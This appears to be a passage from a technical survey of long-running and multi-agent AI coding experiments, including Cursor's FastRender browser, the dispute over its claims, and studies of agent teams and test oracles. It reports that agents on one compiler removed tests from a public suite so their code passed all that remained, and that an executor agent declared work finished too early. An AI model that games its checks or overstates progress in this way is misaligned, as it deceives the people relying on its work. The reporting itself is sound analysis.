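A more direct test of the project's memory used another compiler, written by GLM 5.2. New agents with no access to the earlier conversations continued work on two copies, with GLM 5.2 running one and DeepSeek V4 Flash the other. Both extended the code and added tests. The DeepSeek copy ended up passing all 1,820 programs in its version of a public test suite, but its agents had cut the suite from 1,870 programs, partly by removing tests for features the compiler did not support.

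Genesis also translated 13 modules of MESA, a program that simulates stars, from Fortran into Rust in 33 hours for $10.64. On six numerical tests, the Rust code ran 1.5 to 7 times as fast as the original, and its results differed by at most about three parts in a billion.

Huang and colleagues ran each of these experiments once. People chose the milestones and started each new phase, and the dollar figures include only model charges. The experiments do not show whether short-lived agents did better than long-lived ones would have. Huang and colleagues plan to test that by varying delegation and session length separately.

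### Harness-of-Harness: planning, coding and testing

Hu's Harness-of-Harness replaces the single repeated prompt with three roles, each filled by a new session of the same model. If *S* is the specification, *A* the software, *D* the plan and *E* the evidence from testing, round *t* works as follows:

```
D(t) = Plan(S, E(t-1))
A(t) = Develop(A(t-1), S, D(t))
E(t) = Test(A(t), S, D(t))
```

The planner chooses at most three priorities and lists working features that the developer must not break. Only the developer can change the code. The tester runs a frozen copy, so it cannot repair the code it is judging. Its report goes to the next planner. The loop ends after a set number of rounds.

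The 52% average gain covers three benchmarks, with individual gains ranging from 10% to 83%. The smallest was on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs and GPT-5.5's pass rate on hidden tests rose from 60.4% to 66.5%. The largest was in a win rate against the other configurations in the experiment, and that rate depends on how good those configurations were.

Three rounds also take more computing than one, so Hu had GPT-5.5 build 45 games in the usual way and then continue for two more passes in the same session. Its average score rose from 49.6 to 58.2 out of 100. Harness-of-Harness scored 64.8 after two rounds, with fewer tokens than the three ordinary passes, and 71.5 after three rounds.

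Harness-of-Harness had most of that advantage after one round, when it led by 10 points. After three rounds it led by 13. The first test report arrives too late to affect the first version, so the early lead must come from the planner and the developer's instructions. Later rounds did benefit from the test evidence and code they inherited. The final score fell by 6 points when the planner could not see the test evidence, and by 8 when the developer had to rebuild the game from scratch each round.

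In a longer trial, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the shooting game *Fusepoint*. The written requirements called for a five-minute bomb-defusal mission with 18 enemies. During the 70 rounds, people intervened only to restore the network or model connection when it failed. The agents had extra tools for operating the game engine and for finding or generating artwork.

The testers recorded 81 problems, of which 65 were closed and 16 were still open after round 70. Later changes had brought back 17 problems that a tester had already marked as fixed. Hu did not run an ordinary agent on the same game for comparison, so *Fusepoint* shows that the cycle can keep a project progressing for days, but not how much the cycle contributed to that progress.

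## Dividing one codebase among many agents

A single series of sessions can continue for weeks, but it does only one thing at a time. At Cursor, Lin found that a harness with one agent could build a simple browser without JavaScript but would take far too long to build a complete one. He therefore asked whether ten times the compute could produce ten times the useful work. He settled on his sixth design after the first five fell short.

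### The designs that Cursor abandoned

Lin first asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan for a browser engine and told it to "keep going" whenever it stopped. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the project and got stuck on difficult details. Lin then had it draw a graph of the main tasks and their dependencies, and manually started a separate agent for each task that could go ahead. This produced more code but hardly better results, because the agents could not communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

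In the next design, agents with equal roles shared one file that listed who was doing what. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, each agent had to lock the file, add its claim and unlock it. The agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, tried to take a lock they already had, or edited the file without locking it. More prompting did not help. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three and spent most of their time waiting.

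A lock can limit how much work a group of agents gets done. Only one agent can hold it at a time, so if each agent holds it for a fraction *f* of its working cycle, the group can do the work of at most 1/*f* agents. If agents hold the lock for ten seconds to claim a task and then work for twenty minutes, the limit is about 120 agents. If they hold it for a third of the cycle, the limit is three.

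Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic writes. Agents could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting but exposed another problem, which Lin describes as risk aversion. No agent was responsible for the whole project, so they all avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the code kept changing for long periods without progress.

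In the fourth design, a planner set out the approach and the deliverables, and an executor was solely responsible for achieving them and gave tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. Separating these roles solved many of the coordination problems, but every round lasted as long as its slowest worker. All the planning also came at the start, so an agent that went in the wrong direction could continue until the next round.

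Cursor therefore removed the judge and let the executor plan too, continuously and without waiting for every worker. The new executor paused at random, stopped other agents, wrote code itself, handed out only a few narrow tasks and declared the project finished too early. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs at once, including research, planning, reviewing, merging and deciding when to stop.

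### Planners, workers and handoffs

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for but writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same with its part. Workers carry out the tasks. Each worker has its own copy of the repository, is given no information about the larger system and cannot contact other agents. When a worker finishes, it writes a handoff, which the harness sends to the planner that requested the task.

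Suppose a planner asks a worker to make text wrap inside table cells. The worker does this, but notices that the text-measuring function ignores letter spacing. It mentions the problem in its handoff, and the planner creates a new task to fix it. The planner can do this without reading the table code, and the worker doesn't need to know who else uses the function. Because a handoff arrives as a new message, it can restart a planner that had considered its part done.

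*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes one of these trees working on the browser's CSS code, which styles pages. After 46 hours it had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. Cursor ran about 300 agents on each machine and gave separate parts of the browser to separate machines, reaching a peak of about 2,000 agents.

### Removing the integrator and accepting errors

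The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. The repository had nearly 30,000 commits in late January 2026, so the average over the one-week run was at most about 180 an hour.

Two decisions made this speed possible. The first was to remove the integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all changes and resolved conflicts between them. Hundreds of workers had to wait for this one agent, which at 1,000 commits an hour would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Cursor left the workers to resolve their own conflicts instead. The second was to have planners give the workers different parts of the code, which, according to Lin, is why most commits had no conflicts.

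Cursor also stopped requiring correct code at every commit. If a worker adds an argument to a function that the program calls in forty places, the program does not compile until someone updates those calls. Such an error used to hold up everyone, and many workers left their tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. After the change, the others kept working, and one of them usually fixed the error within a few commits. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, though he gives no figure. He suggests keeping a separate branch for releases, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it.

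Carlini did the opposite and added a strict CI gate when his sixteen agents kept breaking existing features. The two approaches may suit different kinds of error. Lin's examples are typos and changed function calls, which the Rust compiler reports to every agent that builds the code. The compiler doesn't report a feature that starts giving wrong answers, so other agents may build on it before anyone notices. A steady rate of compilation errors is therefore weak evidence that the browser's behaviour was stable.

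### Disk, compilation and package boundaries

Once Cursor had limited each agent's memory, the disk became the bottleneck. The browser was one large block of code, and hundreds of agents compiling it at once read and wrote many gigabytes a second. Git and Cargo, Rust's build tool, also lock shared files while they work. A single programmer rarely notices the locks, but hundreds of agents on one machine have to wait for one another.

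In a later run, the agents split the browser into many crates (Rust packages). Cargo, Rust's build tool, compiles crates separately and reuses earlier results for any crate that a change does not affect. In a program with 50 crates of equal size, changing one that no other crate uses means recompiling only 2% of the code. The split badly broke the browser, but the agents had it working again within days. They then spent far less time waiting for the compiler, and throughput was several times higher.

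Package boundaries also affect how much agents need to know about each other's work. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, turned the choice of boundaries into a calculation. Their program maps which files use which others and looks for a division *P* that minimises

*T(P) = W(P) + αC(P)*

Here *W* is the length of the longest chain of work that must happen in order, *C* is the total strength of the links between files that belong to different agents, and *α* sets how much those links count. Smaller pieces reduce *W* but increase *C*. On 18 Python projects, code built with this method passed 14 percentage points more of the tests than a sequential version's code, and the method ran 2.1 times as fast and cost 35% less. Claude Code teams that organised themselves were faster still, but their code passed fewer tests than the sequential version's. The projects averaged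 only 2,371 lines, so the result may not hold for something as large as a browser.

### Wording the instructions

Lin came to think that prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. When he asked the agents to implement the web's specifications, they spent time on features that pages rarely use. He had assumed they would keep the browser reasonably fast, but they balanced speed against other goals only after he explicitly asked them to and enforced time limits.

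Constraints such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than reminding agents to finish their work. Giving numbers also helped. The planner produced only a few tasks when asked for "many tasks", but was far more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100. Lin advises explaining how to run the project's tests or work with other agents, but not what a model can already do, such as program. He also warns that agents given a checklist neglect whatever is not on it.

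Wording that works for one model may not work for another. When Cursor later tried GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reacted so strongly to literal or emphasised wording that its runs went out of control, and Cursor left the model out of the comparison it was preparing.

### The rebuilt harness

In July 2026, Lin compared Cursor's old harness with a new one in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Both had to write the SQLite database in Rust from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new harness passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

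The old harness did worst with Grok 4.5. It made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times as many as the new harness. It also caused more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and the rate was still rising when Cursor paused the run. The new harness had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the same file, causing 7,771 conflicts. Planners unaware of each other's work also built the same things more than once, and the project grew to 54 crates, including three separate SQL packages, while the new run needed only nine crates.

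Commits per hour are therefore a poor measure of progress, and the low number of conflicts in the browser build did not carry over to every project and model. The new harness replaces Git with its own version control system. A neutral agent takes over part of the integrator's job by resolving merge conflicts, but not every change has to pass through this agent. Agents record design decisions in shared documents, and the system blocks changes to oversized files until an agent splits them. Cursor introduced these changes together, so the comparison cannot show which ones mattered.

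### Why lock files worked for Carlini

Carlini's sixteen agents also used locks and had no leader, but he reports no such waiting. Nobody has tried both schemes on the same project, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

The type of lock probably explains the difference in waiting. With a separate file for each task, an agent could choose another task instead of waiting, and a forgotten file blocked only one task, whereas a forgotten lock on Cursor's shared file blocked every agent. According to a UT Austin lecture on Carlini's build, "any atomic claim plus any file isolation works". An atomic claim either succeeds completely or fails, so two agents can never both claim the same task.

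This does not explain why Cursor's agents still avoided hard tasks after optimistic writes had reduced the waiting. Carlini's finely divided tests may have helped because they gave each agent a small, separate task. His agents had trouble with the Linux kernel, which at first offered no such tasks, and this supports the explanation. The special roles he gave some agents may also have helped, since none of Cursor's equal agents was responsible for the project as a whole. The models may also have mattered, since Carlini used Opus 4.6, which was newer than any model Lin mentions in his early experiments.

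Later work shows that agents can succeed without a hierarchy. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave up to 1,024 agents the same instructions and no leader. Each agent announced its task on a shared board, but others could still work on the same thing. If two claims overlapped, the agents resolved the overlap by direct message. They could also run the program they were rebuilding and compare its output with that of their own version, which gave them a steady supply of small, checkable tasks.

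On five very hard programs, 128 agents passed 28.8% of the hidden tests after six hours, compared with 19.3% for one agent. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Every group had the same amount of time, so larger groups used more agent-hours. Based on the agents' start schedule, the group of 1,024 used about 800 times as many agent-hours as the single agent and about seven times as many as the group of 128, which scored 4.2 points lower.

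### Whether groups check less

When many agents share a project, they may each check their own part without anyone checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient because each treatment costs $4,000 and each discharge $500.

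The teams' programs missed more cases than single agents' programs. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem once they had noticed it. In a statistical analysis across the models, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

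On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only three points, and the same behaviours explained less of it. So a team's performance on one project is a poor predictor of its performance on the next. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to edit any file. Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The tasks were small and forced a conflict between goals, so they do not show how often a compiler or browser team would miss an ordinary bug.

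Teams can run more checks in total than single agents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) counted how often agents on sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks ran their program and the original on the same input. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the median was 56 for teams and 19 for single agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 17 for teams and 15 for single agents.

But checks on the parts can miss faults between them. When a team of agents rebuilt the Lua interpreter, a separate agent wrote each of the nine standard libraries. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's record of active function calls, but no agent provided it. This caused 69 of the team's 76 failures on tests that the single agent passed. Adding agents that only verify may not solve the problem, since such agents accepted many incorrect submissions in *TeamBench* (2026).

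### One agent against many at equal cost

Lyu and colleagues also measured whether teams are worth their cost. They ran Codex with and without subagents on 30 randomly drawn ProgramBench tasks:

| Model | Tests passed by one agent | Tests passed by a team | Cost of the team relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
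| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains are small, and more than half of the largest gain comes from one task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about seven points on average. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well as the team. After spending $3, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 67.6% working alone, while the team had not yet passed a test.

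Teams helped more on hard tasks, where they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points. But much of this gain came from extra checking, which a single agent can also do. A single agent gained 6.7 points when it was given a one-sentence instruction to explore the original program before writing code. This raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for a team. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked longer before stopping, the team's advantage on hard tasks fell to 2.8 points.

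*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,124 runs of three commercial coding agents. Subagents helped most on long tasks and used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens.

Lyu and colleagues then continued three hard tasks for many hours without letting the agents stop early. At equal cost, the team finished clearly ahead of the single agent on one task, about level on another and behind on the third. On the task the team won, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone had put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team had used 22.

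This experiment also comes closest to a fair comparison of restarting, compacting and delegating. After 8 to 12 hours, the single agent's code went separately to a session that continued with compaction, a series of fresh sessions, and a new team. The fresh sessions were ahead of the compacted one after an hour in all six comparisons, but finished clearly ahead in only one. The team improved the code sooner than the fresh sessions, but did not improve it more for the same money.

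The benefit of extra agents also depends on what they do. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Extra agents were most useful for investigating the original program before anyone wrote code. A strong lead agent with sixteen cheap investigators came within 1.4 points of a team of only strong models and cost 70% less. But when the cheap models wrote code, the team scored lower than the strong model did alone.

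In Cursor's SQLite runs, by contrast, strong planners with cheap coders produced similar quality to strong models in both roles. This may be because Cursor's agents had a manual, while Samway's had to discover what each program did. In a smaller test, Samway and colleagues gave agents the file layout and unit tests of the Python libraries they had to write, and extra agents helped most by writing code.

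## The Cursor browser and the dispute over what it showed

Cursor announced its agents' browser, FastRender, in mid-January 2026. Within two days programmers were arguing about whether it worked at all and how much of it the agents had written. Part of the confusion came from people at Cursor describing the project differently.

### What Cursor's people claimed

Lin's research post of 14 January was the most cautious account. He wrote that the agents had spent close to a week building a browser "from scratch", producing over 1 million lines of code in 1,000 files. He showed pages the browser had rendered. He also linked to the code, but didn't say whether a reader could run it.

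Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, went further on X. He wrote "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor", according to a copy of the post in a Hacker News discussion started by pavlov, and put its size at more than 3 million lines. He said the rendering engine was from scratch and included HTML parsing, layout and a custom JavaScript engine. He also wrote that the browser "kind of works", still had problems and was far behind the engines in Chrome and Safari. Goldman reported that the post had over 6 million views.

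Lin gave a fuller history a week later in his interview with Willison. FastRender had begun as a personal project in November, and the official research lasted about three weeks. The famous week-long run was the longest single run. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. But people had split the browser into separate streams of work and written the instructions for each, so "without human intervention" fairly describes a run but not the whole project.

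### One million lines or three

Lin's and Truell's figures probably differ because they counted differently. They gave the figures in the same week, so the repository's growth can't explain the gap. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor while grappling with* (Buntz, 2026) puts the repository at 3.16 million lines in 5,732 Rust files, including other people's libraries, test files and the agents' scratch folders.

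Two other figures are closer to Lin's. In April, Jordan Topoleski, Cursor's chief operating officer, gave a figure of 1.3 million lines in six days, and in late January Willison gave one of about 1.6 million lines of Rust. Agents were still adding code on 22 January, so these may be similar counts from different dates.

None of the totals is a good measure of how complete the browser is. A commenter in the pavlov discussion counted a little over 300,000 lines of Rust in Servo, an established browser engine, excluding tests, comments and blank lines. Servo keeps some components in other repositories. A developer whose layout library both projects use said that Servo displayed Google's home page better than FastRender did.

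### Whether the code compiled

Lin's post gave no build instructions and did not identify a version known to work. On 16 January, a developer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to compile the browser produced 34 errors. The developer then ran Rust's compilation check on each of the latest 100 commits, and every one failed. The project's CI runs were also failing, some because of errors in the CI configuration, but recent changes had been added to the codebase anyway.

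The public history supports these findings, but 100 commits are too few to show that the browser had never compiled, which embedding-shapes also suspected. The repository had nearly 30,000 commits a week later. Lin told Willison he believed the agents had made thousands of commits an hour at their peak, so 100 commits may cover only a few minutes.

Others did get the browser running, including one developer who spent two hours fixing errors and found that some pages took a minute to load. Another commenter recalled reading that the code had compiled about an hour before the announcement and that later changes broke it, but had kept no notes. Checking older commits could show whether an earlier version compiled. The screenshots suggest that some version ran.

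Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied on Hacker News that the harness sometimes left the repository incomplete "but does converge", and that he had merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build and CI. Cursor had tolerated such errors on purpose, at a rate Lin called stable.

Even when the error rate is stable, it can be high enough that almost no commits compile. Suppose one commit in ten introduces an error, and an agent fixes each error thirty commits later. On average, three errors are present at once. If errors arrive independently, only about 5% of commits (e⁻³) are free of them. A single error in a million lines is enough to stop a build, which helps to reconcile the failed builds with Lin's description of the code, quoted by Buntz, as "99% compilable".

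Embedding-shapes found that the code first passed the check in a commit made early on 16 January, and doubted that agents had made the repairs. The author names and email addresses in the history changed around that time, and one commit came from a rented Amazon server. The server is weak evidence of human work, since Cursor ran its agents on large remote machines. The names are also weak evidence, because they identify the account that made a commit, not whether a person or an agent wrote the change. Lin called the repaired version a snapshot of "the system's progress", which implies that agents did the work, but the repository is not enough to confirm it.

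By 19 January the build problem had been fixed. Willison wrote in a note on Lin's post that he had followed the new instructions on his Mac and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. On his own blog, the browser drew a closing quotation mark several times instead of once. Four days later Lin showed him Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub pages, which were usable but slow to appear.

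### What came from other projects

The other main complaint was about the words "from scratch". On Hacker News, nindalf found that FastRender's dependency list included html5ever and cssparser, two libraries from Servo, along with a package for running QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. The user concluded that the browser was simply calling code written by people. In the other discussion, pavlov called the browser a non-functional wrapper for Servo.

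A list of packages does not show how much a program uses them, and several people examined the code more closely. The table compares the parts Truell listed with what these people and Lin reported.

| Part of the engine | Where the code came from |
|---|---|
| HTML parsing | Servo's library splits the text into tags and other pieces |
| CSS cascade (deciding which style rule wins) | FastRender's own code, with a Servo library that matches rules to elements |
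| Layout | Own code for blocks, lines of text and tables; the Taffy library for flexbox and grid, two newer ways of arranging boxes |
| Text shaping (choosing and placing letter forms) | The HarfBuzz library, within FastRender's own text system |
| Painting | Own code, using existing graphics libraries |
| JavaScript engine | A custom engine, unfinished and switched off; QuickJS was also present |

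The engine was therefore not a "wrapper for Servo", but it was not written entirely "from scratch" either. Taffy's developer confirmed that the flexbox and grid code was his. The older layout modes looked custom to him, similar to Servo's but not the same, though he had not compared them closely. Willison also concluded from the display errors that the browser was not a wrapper, since a finished engine would not have made such obvious mistakes.

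Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen nearly all the libraries and that he had never told them what to write themselves. Taffy was left over from the project's early days. The agents had copied it into the repository and modified it, and a new experiment was removing it. An agent had added QuickJS because it needed a JavaScript engine before the agents building one had finished, and had left a note to replace QuickJS later. On Hacker News, Lin proposed that a project could still count as "from scratch" if it used only libraries that other major browsers use, a standard that HarfBuzz meets but Taffy doesn't.

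The custom JavaScript engine also started from a human's existing code. Lin described its folder as a copy of his personal JavaScript parser project, placed there so that the agents could change it more easily. The repository's history could show how much the agents added to his code, but none of the participants in these discussions measured it.

The browser had a JavaScript engine, but JavaScript was turned off. When nindalf challenged Lin to open Acid3, a browser test that relies on JavaScript, another user posted a screenshot in which the page asked the visitor to turn JavaScript on. Lin later confirmed to Willison that the agents had put JavaScript behind a switch and set it to off while they worked on the engine. Truell's list had not indicated this.

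Some critics also suspected the agents of copying code without importing it. One commenter found a function in FastRender with the same name and the same one-line description as a function in Servo's styling code. The function only returns a stored setting, and any two programmers might write it almost identically, so the match is weak evidence of copying. Stefan Todoran, a blogger, pointed out that the agents' planning documents showed they had used Servo and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, as guides. This supports his objection to "from scratch" but doesn't show how much code the agents copied.

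### Whether it matters that the browser was only an experiment

Lin told Willison that Cursor had meant FastRender as a test of the harness, not as usable software. The project's front page (wilsonzlin, *FastRender*) also describes it as an experimental engine for research into parallel agents. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

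This answers anyone who expected a rival to Chrome, but embedding-shapes had asked only for a browser that compiles and can display a simple page. Outsiders could not check even that from Cursor's announcement. In an opinion piece in The Register, Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols sensibly advised readers to look at the repository before believing the hype.

Code quality matters even in an experiment, because Cursor was testing whether many agents could keep making progress on one project. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer quoted by Buntz, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and said its design could never support a real web engine. He was open to using AI to build one, but wanted people involved at every level, with agents adding features by following patterns that experts had approved. One Hacker News commenter found the same CSS property defined twice in different files, which suggests that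 the agents had lost track of existing code.

An analysis from February is consistent with Terzian's view of the design. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) scored the code 2.1 out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which is in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. The company estimates that a change to FastRender would take about four times as long as a similar change to a system that scored 4. The company sells the tool that produced these scores. It analysed the code but did not test how well the browser displayed pages. Its estimates come from ordinary software projects, so they may not predict how quickly agents could make a change.

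Software Improvement Group also estimated that writing this much Rust would take about 110 person-years. It based the estimate on a total of over 3 million lines, so if that total includes the copied libraries, the estimate overstates what the agents produced.

### One person and one agent

Embedding-shapes then built a browser too, called one-agent-one-browser. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the developer directed a single Codex agent for three days and ended up with about 20,000 lines of Rust. The browser uses no outside Rust packages, but it relies on the operating system (Windows, macOS or Linux) to draw text and images.

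Willison tried the browser on his own blog. Everything was in the right place, including the colour gradients and a small vector icon, except for one missing image. He had expected a browser to take millions of lines of code and an elaborate system of many agents. The result changed his mind, and he now predicted that by 2029 a small team with AI help would build a browser fit for everyday use.

FastRender had about 80 times as many lines of code. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate that it used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would cost several million dollars at list prices. Both projects used GPT-5.2, so the model does not explain the difference. Most of what Cursor had shown was static pages, and displaying a few of those reasonably well evidently doesn't require a million lines or hundreds of agents.

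The developer argued that if one person with one agent could match hundreds of agents, then the answer to whether more agents can scale up autonomous coding was probably more pessimistic than some had expected. Lin had called the answer "more optimistic" than he expected. Imustaskforhelp repeated the developer's argument on Hacker News.

Comparing the two browsers does not settle the dispute. A person guided the smaller one's agent throughout, giving it a screenshot of each page in Firefox, asking it to add the missing features, and checking the result before moving to the next page. Cursor wanted to know what agents could do without such guidance. The smaller browser also has no JavaScript engine, while FastRender's agents were trying to write one and to cover far more of the web's standards. Nobody ran both browsers through the same conformance suite, so there is no measure of how much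 more FastRender's extra code enabled it to do.

A closer comparison would have been one agent working alone for three days, or one person directing several agents. The ProgramBench experiments by Lyu and colleagues are better evidence about the value of extra agents. In those experiments, a single agent did at least as well as a team at the same cost.

### Cursor's other builds

Lin's January post also listed a language server (a program that gives code editors features such as error checking), a Windows 7 emulator and a spreadsheet modelled on Excel. All three were still in progress, and Cursor mainly reported how many commits and lines of code each had, which does not show whether any of them worked.

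The spreadsheet's public CI record is no more informative. A commenter in the pavlov discussion counted 160,469 runs, of which 247 (about 0.15%) had succeeded, but attributed the failures to the account having reached its spending limit. Runs that stop for that reason don't show whether the code works and give the agents no feedback, so any useful testing had to happen elsewhere. Cursor's SQLite comparison in July was more informative because a hidden test suite scored the finished programs.

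Two smaller jobs from the January post could be checked against a working product. In one, agents moved Cursor's interface between two web toolkits, from Solid to React, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's CI and early checks, but Lin said it still needed careful review. In the other, a long-running agent rewrote the video rendering in a forthcoming product and made it 25 times faster. Cursor merged that code, and Lin expected it to reach customers soon.

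## Test suites, specifications and reference programs as the agents' guide

Cursor's browser agents had copies of the official web standards in their repository, as Willison noted when he linked to Lin's post, but the browser still made obvious display errors. A standard describes correct behaviour, but agents can't run it to detect mistakes. To correct itself for days without a person, an agent needs a check that it can run and that gives a reliable verdict quickly enough for it to try again. Programmers call anything that can give such a verdict an oracle. In *There's something odd happening in software engineering*, a developer writing as 0x4d44 found that the worse the oracle was, the more time they had to spend supervising.

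| Guide | What it settles | What it leaves open | How quickly it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The intended behaviour, including cases that no test covers | Whether the program follows it, and anything the text leaves vague | Only after the agent has interpreted it and written its own checks |
| Conformance suite | The correct output for each input in the suite | All other inputs, and usually speed and security | Seconds for one test, sometimes hours for a large suite |
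| Reference program | The output for any input the agent tries | Which inputs to try, and which quirks are mistakes | Usually seconds for each input |
| Visual or human judgement | Appearance, usability and design | Details that the judge overlooks | Slowly, and only when someone is available to look |

### Agents that have only a specification

Ordinary documentation is much vaguer than the HTML standard, which even defines how a browser should read invalid pages. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found developers' documentation so incomplete that they had to produce detailed specifications for 165 programs from the programs' tests. They then asked six coding agents to use each specification for two separate tasks, writing the program and writing a test suite for it.

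The agents were much better at writing programs than at writing test suites. Their programs passed 82% of the reference tests on average. To grade the agents' test suites, Egashira and colleagues made about 74 faulty copies of each original program, each breaking one requirement. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote suites that caught 55.5% of the faulty copies. GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, and the other four agents' caught fewer than 40%. Most of the tests were correct, but the suites left out important inputs. For example, one specification required a command to accept several file paths, and a faulty copy ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one path, so it missed the fault.

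Giving the agents the original program to run did not improve their test suites, probably because running it shows the expected output for an input but not which inputs to try. An agent with only a specification may therefore finish with a mostly working program whose remaining mistakes are not caught by any of its tests.

Agents also write checks that are stricter than the specification. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents on 291 tasks. None turned the specifications into faithful checks on more than 63% of the tasks, and the false alarms came from these overly strict checks. Such a check could lead an agent to "repair" code that was already right.

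### JustHTML and its port to JavaScript

An HTML parser turns the text of a web page into a tree of nested elements, and most of the difficulty is in handling malformed HTML. In `<b>one<p>two</b>three`, the bold text starts before a paragraph and ends inside it. The HTML standard requires the parser to treat this as `<b>one</b><p><b>two</b>three</p>`. The html5lib-tests suite contains thousands of inputs with their expected results, in a format that can be used to test a parser written in any programming language.

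*How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* (Stenström, 2025) describes building an HTML parser in Python against these tests over "a couple of months on off-hours". Stenström chose HTML because the suite would let the agents measure their own progress. He told GitHub Copilot to keep working without asking questions and approved most commands in advance. The agent's parser passed fewer than 1% of the tests when he first connected the suite, and about 30% after many small fixes. Stenström then decided that each HTML tag should have its own handler. The agent reorganised the code, and after further rounds of work the parser passed every test.

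The parser was three times slower than html5lib, an older Python parser. An agent rewrote part of it in Rust, a language Stenström doesn't know, and the result barely matched html5lib's speed. He then found html5ever, Servo's fast Rust parser, and almost deleted his project. Instead, he threw away the code and started a new Python version, having the agent consult html5ever. The new version went from passing under 1% of the same tests to passing all of them.

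This version was also slower than html5lib. Stenström gave the agents a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, and 100,000 popular web pages for speed tests. Only Gemini 3 Pro made progress with these tools. He also found that the tests never ran large parts of the code, so he had the agent delete those parts. This cut one component from 786 lines to 453. Worried that he had removed too much, he asked for a fuzzer, a program that generates awkward random input. The agent fixed each crash and added a test for it, until the parser could handle 3 million generated pages without crashing.

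The finished parser has about 3,000 lines. The agents wrote all the code, but Stenström reviewed it, made the commits himself and steered the design. In *JustHTML is a fascinating example of vibe engineering in action*, Willison (2025) compared Stenström's role to a lead architect's.

Willison's own project needed far less human input. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (2025), he describes giving Codex the Python code, the test suite and an empty folder, and asking for a written plan. He read the plan and added an early milestone, a parser that could handle one simple, valid page. After Codex built that, he told it to set up CI and then "do the rest". He bought a Christmas tree and watched a film while it worked. It paused for 39 minutes when it reached his subscription's usage limit, and he restarted it with "Keep going". Two more prompts added a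 demonstration page and documentation.

In total, Willison wrote eight prompts. After about four hours he had 9,000 lines of JavaScript in 43 commits, and the tokens would have cost $29.41 at list prices. The agent's closing report listed 8,892 passing tests and 13 that it had skipped because they involved scripts. (Willison gives the size of the suite as 9,200, and Stenström mentions more than 8,500 passing tests.)

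The four hours are not comparable with Stenström's months, because Codex was translating a finished parser for which he had already made the design decisions. Codex also ran on a newer model than the ones he started with.

### Reference programs and differential testing

A reference program can supply the output for any input, while a conformance suite covers only a fixed list. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program a "comprehensive but opaque oracle". An agent can observe any of its behaviour but learns only about the cases it tries.

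Differential testing tries very large numbers of cases automatically. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described the method after using it on C compilers: generate an input, give it to two or more comparable programs, and investigate if their results differ. Suppose an agent is writing a C compiler and uses GCC as the reference. The generator produces a program that includes this line:

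```
printf("%d\n", -7 / 2);
```

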